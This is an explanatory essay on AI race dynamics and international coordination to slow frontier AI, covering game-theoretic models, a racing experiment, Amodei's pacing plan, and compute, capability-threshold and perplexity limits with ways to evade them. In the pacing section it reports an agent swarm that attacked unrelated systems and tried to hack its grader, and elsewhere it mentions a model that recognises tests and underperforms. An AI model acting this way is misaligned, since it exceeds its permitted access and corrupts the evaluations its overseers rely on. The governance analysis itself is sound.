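Suppose ten equal firms race to AGI, success is worth 5 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 10. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, reaching AGI is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, even to the winner. A firm that quits still faces the catastrophe its rivals might cause, so it expects −4 if its departure leaves the risk unchanged. If it stays, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects −3.7. Every firm therefore stays, although all of them would get 0 if none raced. In UChicago News'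 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing at a loss. This may also explain why some company leaders call for regulation while they invest billions in the technology, since a rule that slows everyone could leave each of them better off.

### Cheaper computing and subsidies

In the race model, adding a unit of safety is equally hard however capable the AI is. Jensen and colleagues let the difficulty vary with capability. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Its performance is proportional to *X*ₚ^β. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to *X*ₛ^α divided by performance to the power of θ. A high θ means that stronger systems are much harder to make safe.

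Suppose computing gets cheaper, a developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance, and α and β are both 0.5. Performance doubles. The extra safety work on its own would double the odds of a safe outcome, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. The odds therefore rise by about 41% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 29% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues modelled identical developers who choose how to divide their computing between safety and performance, and found that cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

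A government that wants more safety could also make computing cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely. When stronger systems are considerably harder to make safe, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer than the weaker one, since a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. If they are harder still to make safe, moderate subsidies to any developer reduce safety. If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer does more good, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety.

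Subsidising the more careful developer does not always improve safety. If "careful" means believing that safety is expensive, subsidising that developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only when their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If "careful" means expecting to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful developer often gives more safety, because a lead relieves the pressure that makes it cut corners, whereas the careful one would have cut fewer corners anyway.

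These results complicate MIRI's earlier hope that a careful project would get ahead of the others. A very large lead helps in the model, but modest help for the careful side can backfire. Jensen and colleagues checked most of these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers rather than proving them. The model also assumes a fixed prize for winning. A developer that valued higher performance for its own sake might use a large subsidy to build faster instead of more safely.

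### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe AI competition as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players do better if both hold back than if both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race if they cannot bind themselves to hold back. In a *stag hunt*, each player does best when both cooperate, so neither wants to defect if the other cooperates. A hunter who leaves to catch a rabbit gives up a share of the stag, which is worth more. But if each hunter expects the other to leave, both settle for rabbits.

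Carlsmith gives an example in which AI development is a stag hunt. A country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 1, a shared future at 0.75, a future its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

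| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too, since rushing has a value of 0.35 and holding back has a value of 0.20. If the rival holds back, the country should also hold back, because leading the world is not worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If the rival sees its own position the same way, neither has a reason to rush once each expects the other to hold back. With these values, the country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do so.

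The expectation of a race can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its rival will certainly race gives the rival a reason to do so. Carlsmith argues that credible signs of willingness to cooperate can make cooperation more likely.

The example stops being a stag hunt if holding back reduces the risk too little. If the risk when both wait were above 33% instead of 10%, the country would prefer to rush alone. Enough enmity has the same effect. If each side considered a future led by its rival no better than extinction, and a shared future worth 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth only 0.45 and rushing alone would again be better. In both cases the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need a way to punish or prevent defection.

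In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher works out how large the risk must be if the alternative to racing is never to build superintelligence. Let winning be worth *W*, let a catastrophe cost *D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while holding back is worth 0. Mutual restraint is stable when

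*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50% for holding back to be the better choice. The threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The threshold doesn't depend on how much a player would dislike losing, because a player whose rival holds back has no race to lose.

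The threshold is the same as for a single decision-maker choosing between unrestricted AI and no AI, except that *W* now also includes the value of beating a rival. Restraint is therefore stable only if each player would turn down the gamble even without competition. On Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, the threshold is 97%, because the present world is worth so little compared with success. A reader of the essay made a similar point, that a powerful person might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a person might race at almost any risk if the alternative was going without superintelligence, but would have much less reason to race if restraint meant building the same system some years later and more safely, as in Carlsmith's example.

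The essay quotes two opponents of restraint who doubt that a rival would keep to an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a few months' lead in superintelligence could be permanent, so each side would fear a sudden "breakout" by the other. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons, because a country that loses the race has no chance to retaliate. In a stag hunt, these arguments give each side reason to doubt that the other is holding back, but no reason to break a pact that it knows the other is keeping. That knowledge would depend on good verification.

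The game changes if the rival in Carlsmith's example thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe. The rival values rushing alone at 1 and mutual restraint at 0.75, so it rushes whatever the first country does. If both rush, it still expects 0.75 and gets the benefits of AI sooner than under mutual restraint, so it would not want an agreement. The first country, which still believes in the danger, then does better by rushing too. Only the first country would gain from mutual restraint, so the game is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to cooperate would not help, though evidence that changed the rival's beliefs could.

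### Races in simulations and experiments

Developers might copy whatever seems to work instead of calculating the best choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates a large population of developers who imitate more successful ones. Earlier work on the same model showed that unsafe development can spread even when everyone would be better off if all were safe. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, this happens when the chance of disaster from unsafe work is between about 33% and 78%. Unsafe development spreads less when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, so regulators might achieve a lot by influencing those few.

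Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one other player. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

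The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but could lose everything in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won under the 60% rule had a 30% chance of losing everything.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how likely they were to choose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

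They also found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. That could mean players were responding to each other, or just that some pairs were more reckless than others. The analysis planned in advance gave each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, when a player's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about 33%, and chance could plausibly explain the difference (*p* = 0.057).

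The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people less careful, but a new experiment should test this as a prediction made in advance.

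Theory does not predict this pattern in every race either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

Laboratory races can show that people sometimes take risks because of what a rival does, but they are a poor guide to how often AI companies or governments would. The players in this experiment were strangers who risked a few pounds over about ten rounds, could not talk to each other, and answered to no boards, regulators or voters. They also saw every move their rival made, which real competitors do not. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the winner. In a real catastrophe the loser would suffer too, which might make people more careful, or might lead them to think they had nothing to gain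 by staying behind. Every player also faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to unsafe behaviour.

### How an advantage compounds

Unlike a race, much economic competition has no finish line. People who invest in unsafe AI systems because these earn more can keep gaining influence even if nobody ever wins outright. Christiano estimates in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* that a tenfold productivity advantage multiplies relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether the tenfold advantage is applied to the economy's average growth or to the return on other investments.

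An economy that grows by 4% a year and investments that return 10% roughly reproduce his range. At ten times those rates, 40% and 100% a year, an investment grows about 29-fold and 1,024-fold over ten years. Everyone else's resources grow too, so the gain in relative influence is about 20-fold and 400-fold. This correction makes little difference to the conclusion. If unsafe investors begin with 1% of all resources, they hold between 17% and 80% ten years later.

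A 10% advantage, such as growth of 4.4% instead of 4% or a return of 11% instead of 10%, increases relative influence by only 4% to 9% in a decade. The same investors would go from 1% of resources to less than 1.1%, which leaves plenty of time for laws and social pressure to work. An agreement on a restricted design can therefore survive some cheating for years if the design costs 10% more, but not if it costs ten times as much.

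The calculation assumes that unsafe investors keep finding equally good uses for their money and that nobody responds. Returns would probably fall as the best opportunities ran out, and governments could tax or ban the investments. An unsafe system might also cause a disaster long before its owners became rich.

### Safety work at each level of capability

Racing can reduce safety even if a developer never cuts its safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask what happens if racing doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of systems, and use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. If a generation normally lasts a year and 500 people work on safety, racing cuts the work they do in that generation from 500 researcher-years to 250. Competition may reduce it further by drawing people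 and AI systems away from safety. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become less useful if a developer feels unable to stop when a system fails them.

Supporters of racing can argue that slowing down everywhere would also delay the advanced AI that safety researchers need. This is a good reason to save most of a delay for when such systems exist, as Bostrom recommends. But it does not make up for the months lost to racing, because a racing developer spends less time with every generation of AI, including those most useful for safety research.

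A better argument for racing is that the rival may race whatever anyone else does. Most of the danger then exists anyway, and a country that holds back mainly raises its rival's chance of winning. Racing could even improve safety if the more careful side gains a lead and later uses it to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". In the race model with an enmity of 0.5, increasing the careful team's lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises its safety from 0.4 to 1. However, Carlsmith warns that if everyone races for a lead, nobody may gain a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a lead could disappear suddenly.

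Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In one of their tables of illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, whatever its rival does.

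The case for holding back therefore depends on how much a country can influence its rival. If racing would certainly provoke the rival into racing too, racing has a payoff of 1. Holding back is then better if it makes the rival less than two-thirds likely to race. With the same payoffs, a government that expects to have no influence on its rival does better by racing.

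## What "well coordinated" requires

An agreement can give governments and companies an influence over their rivals that they lack on their own. If it requires them to give up a lot of capability, the group has to meet seven conditions:

1. Every developer able to build the unrestricted system belongs to the group, or the group can hold it back.
2. Members agree enough about the danger to accept the same limit.
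3. They can measure the limit.
4. They can check that the others are keeping to it.
5. Breaking it costs a member more than it gains.
6. Each member finds its share of the loss tolerable.
7. The law allows the agreement.

If the loss is small, a group can fall short on several of these, because cheats and outsiders then gain influence only slowly.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan Dario Amodei published in September 2026, shows how hard these conditions are to meet. He calls for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm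 of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe these problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

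His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer, meaning a company or state project building the most capable AI of its time, gives a team of outsiders such as METR roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
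- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's ranking of possible global agreements. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The ban would require giving up almost no capability, while the speed limit would require giving up the most.

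### Including or restraining every capable developer

One capable outsider can undo an agreement to give up AI capability, so how long the agreement can last depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

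In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This means that, without an agreement with China, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. With a six-month lead, they could stop for six months or go at half speed for a year.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also says the right choices can make the risks very small, but he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

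How much a short delay can achieve depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 30% and each year of work removes 18% of what remains, a six-month delay lowers it to 27% and a two-year delay to 20%. Getting it down to 1% takes 17 years. If each year removes 63% instead, a six-month delay lowers the risk to 18% and a two-year delay to 4%. Reaching 1% then takes about three and a half years. Amodei's hope for a year or two is therefore reasonable if safety research goes very well, but a six-month lead would not allow a delay that long.

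Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. This last resort is close to Amodei's plan if the third step fails.

Members can also hold outsiders back by denying them hardware. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In his September essay, Amodei asks Washington to stop selling China both, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. This would lengthen the lead, but it may also make the third step harder, because China is unlikely to welcome a proposal to slow down together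 from someone who also wants to cut off its chips. China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's plan with hostility, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

A few writers ask whether the United States needs Chinese agreement. *America First* suggests that the United States might be able to pace AI unilaterally, on the grounds that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that a country considering a slowdown needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. AEI's position is stronger for a delay of several years, because unilateral pacing works only while the US lead lasts.

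### How much the members have to agree

A member that thinks superintelligence is safe sees the whole capability loss as waste, so the larger the loss, the more the members' beliefs matter. The best evidence of shared belief within the industry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They warn that automating AI research could push capability beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing.

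The signatories include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would help if AI development is a stag hunt. A researcher who privately fears a race has little reason from that fear alone to expect others to cooperate, but may become more confident that they will after seeing a rival's chief scientist on the same list.

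The statement is weaker evidence that the companies would accept a large loss. People chose whether to sign, so we can't infer from the number of signatures what most employees believe. The signatories also asked for the option to slow down, which is much easier to support than a particular limit. Amodei and Lifland both favour slowing AI, but they disagree by years about how long it should take.

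Governments agree even less. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Chinese experts Qi quotes thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. If the Chinese government believes this, it will see a proposed limit as an attempt to gain an advantage over China.

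Members do not all need the same reasons for supporting a halt. Scher and colleagues point out that a country unconcerned about misalignment might support one because it fears mass unemployment or a rival's military advantage. Members with different reasons could agree on when to stop but disagree about when to restart. A proof that the next system was safe would satisfy a member that feared losing control of AI, but alarm one that feared the system would obey its rival.

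### Three ways to measure a limit

An agreement to "slow down" is too vague to enforce. One more specific option, which Lifland's group prefers, is to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research, including experiments and training but not serving customers. That computing power comes from large, conspicuous data centres, and nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is to apply the cap.

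A developer could get around such a cap by recording research as customer service or safety work. Checking its records would require access that companies have so far refused. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided computing between improving capability and improving safety, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

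A fixed cap on computing also becomes looser over time, even if nobody cheats. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same amount of computing achieves what once took eight times as much. To keep capability constant, the group would have to halve the cap every eight months.

A second candidate is a set of capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, for example by carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack in tests, its developer has to stop until the developer presents a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the next step. Amodei favours blocking models that cross thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This measure is the closest to the danger, and it includes a way for development to continue. Carlsmith also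 wants restraint to work in stages, with standards that developers can meet.

The weakness is that people have to judge both the tests and the argument. A developer could test a model half-heartedly so that it seems to fall short of a threshold, or the model could recognise the test and underperform. The developer also writes the safety case and has a strong incentive to make it persuasive. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, though he agrees that governments should have the power to block dangerous models.

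In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a third measure, *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the word fragments that actually come next in a passage of *N* fragments. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gives every correct fragment a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and it has tended to go with better reasoning, mathematics and hacking. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

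*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes a suggestion that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From these scores, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, models would have taken 22 months to reach a limit set 0.04 below the current level, but at the new rate they would take only three. A group would therefore have to agree on a limit quickly, before its members passed it.

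Unlike a computing cap, perplexity reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than computing alone for this reason. But a developer can make a capable model look weak on this measure. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so get a poor perplexity score.

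A developer could also use a subtler version of this trick. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test text, and the developer trains its model to assign that symbol a probability of one in a million where it would normally assign one in ten. Log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln 100,000, about 0.115, which would hide almost nine months of progress at the 2026 rate. Inspectors could catch this by examining individual predictions, but not from a single published score. Even so, Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a safety case, because it is a concrete number.

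A bigger problem, even without deception, is that perplexity leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which developers do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier of such models. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

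The cap might achieve less because developers would move their effort to whatever it didn't restrict. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica's summary of two of these drawbacks, a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

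| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing spent on AI research | Resources for experiments and training | Better methods that need less computing | Record research as other work, or use hidden chips |
| Capability thresholds with safety cases | What a model can do, and the evidence that it is safe | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Test weakly, or write a persuasive but poor case |
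| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning | Make the model predict some text badly on purpose |

Each measure covers a gap in another, so a group facing a large loss should use several. A computing cap could slow the research. The group could then track perplexity to see whether efficiency gains were undoing the cap, and use capability tests to decide when to tighten or lift it. Larsen and colleagues see perplexity limits as one possible part of a larger system.

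### Checking compliance

Members have much to gain from cheating, so they will not rely on one another's word. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, are an attempt to solve this problem inside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation and earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

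The METR assessment partly supports Karpf. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled alarmed many experts, which shows that outside evaluators can produce unwelcome results. But Anthropic decided what METR could examine and did not let it publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. An agreement would have to give evaluators rights that no member could withdraw. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards this by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators.

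Countries that distrust each other would need checks that do not depend on a company's cooperation. Scher and colleagues at MIRI base their proposed treaty on the chips. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some existing ones, though people could keep using existing models.

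To enforce this, states would first find the chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, at first through physical access and later, perhaps, through tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

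The limit of 16 chips leaves a modest gap in monitoring. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week but takes two years to reach 10^24. Someone trying to cheat by training a frontier model would need thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

Better training methods are easier to hide than chips, and they weaken a limit on computing power. If the computing needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, then after 16 months a permitted run could match one that would have needed four times the limit at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the inspections, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Carlsmith considers restrictions on research the hardest part to verify. He calculates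 that if the leader paused and methods kept improving at that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause should slow this progress, though AI systems that do research could speed it up.

He tentatively concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI that could end the world. He is much less confident about decades. Verification may therefore be good enough for Amodei's year or two but not for what Lifland's position requires, unless safety research moves quickly or inspectors get much better at finding hidden research.

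### Making the agreement worth keeping

Suppose a member gains *G* by cheating if nobody notices, and loses *P* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *d*. The member keeps the agreement if

*dP* > (1 − *d*)*G*

The penalty has to exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and it has to be more than nine times the gain if the chance is 10%. Giving up more capability raises the gain, *G*, so it requires better inspections, harsher penalties or both.

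The treaty would use trade sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and states could disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort. Ordinary sanctions might not deter a country that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage. Carlsmith suggests that members could build approved data centres in places where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. This might make a breach pointless, but it also creates a risk of war, and the threat works only against data centres that the others know about.

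Companies also face informal penalties. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. Losing a few recruits may persuade a company to adopt a safeguard that gives up little, but it is unlikely to make one accept a tenfold loss.

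A member may also leave because it thinks it is giving up too much. Amodei argues that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But equal limits can affect the leader and its rival differently. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs a year instead of six months to reach the present American level.

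Washington may object that the treaty's halt is unfair, just as Beijing may object to a speed limit. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The most promising bargain would probably combine a limit with compensation for the side that loses more, such as access to chips under inspection.

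### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An agreement to release weaker models, or to delay releases, could fall under that ban even if its purpose was safety. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since a slower race would also save the companies some money and let them charge more for existing products. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

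The companies could ask for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. Companies can adopt safeguards on their own, and each could separately adopt a perplexity limit, as Pachocki proposes. Acting separately may reduce the legal risk, but a separate promise is easier to drop than a joint one, and it gives a company no way to hold its rivals to theirs.

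A law that sets the limit for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this approach within one country, since governments already require approval for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations. Amodei proposes such legislation in his November essay. For a large capability loss, a law is much better than a deal because it also provides inspectors and penalties. However, a country's legislature can't bind foreign rivals.

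### A long lead instead of an agreement

A single careful project with a long enough lead could avoid most of these conditions by giving up that lead, since it would not need anyone's consent, an agreed measure or a rival's inspectors. It would still have to judge correctly how far ahead it was and then slow down, perhaps while investors and its own government pressed it to keep going.

The lead may also shrink while the project uses it. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A project could protect itself by not releasing its best model, but would then lose the income that pays for its research.

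A project can use its lead to delay, but it can't rely on that lead to use a restricted design indefinitely. Once the lead is gone, the project has to return to full speed or fall behind. Carlsmith notes that a developer could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use. This might help the remaining developers, but it does not restrain them.

### Who would hold the power

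Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power, so strong coordination may prevent one disaster but make another possible. He worries less about regulators within a country, because they can approve a technology without owning it. The American aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them, and several manufacturers still compete.

This separation is harder to keep between rival states. To approve the next American system, an international body would have to study how it works, and some of its staff might pass what they learned to Beijing. Such a leak could speed up secret projects and shorten the time the agreement was supposed to provide. States could avoid this by sharing all their methods or merging their projects, or one state could become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest. A merged or dominant project would both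 control the most powerful AI and decide what people may build.

Checking for forbidden research adds to the danger. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident of finding every secret project would be frightening in itself, and much worse than monitoring chips. A government could use that surveillance against journalists or political opponents as easily as against rogue programmers.

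Unrestrained development can also concentrate power, in one company or country, so the risk of concentrating power through coordination should be compared with that risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but believe the present course creates more. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting dates on which their powers expire. Expiry dates limit abuse, but they also mean that every member knows when the race might resume.

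Several critics of Amodei's plan ask who should set the pace. Karpf objects that the industry would be regulating itself, and that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which Karpf sees as currently winning the race. This conflict of interest does not make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else write the rules. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the task to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

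The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should play a central part in setting the standards. Scher and colleagues would instead start with an executive council of only the United States and China, because a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. A broader body would have a better claim to decide for everyone, but it would be slower, and each new member with access to the technical evidence could leak it.

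## What developers have given up so far

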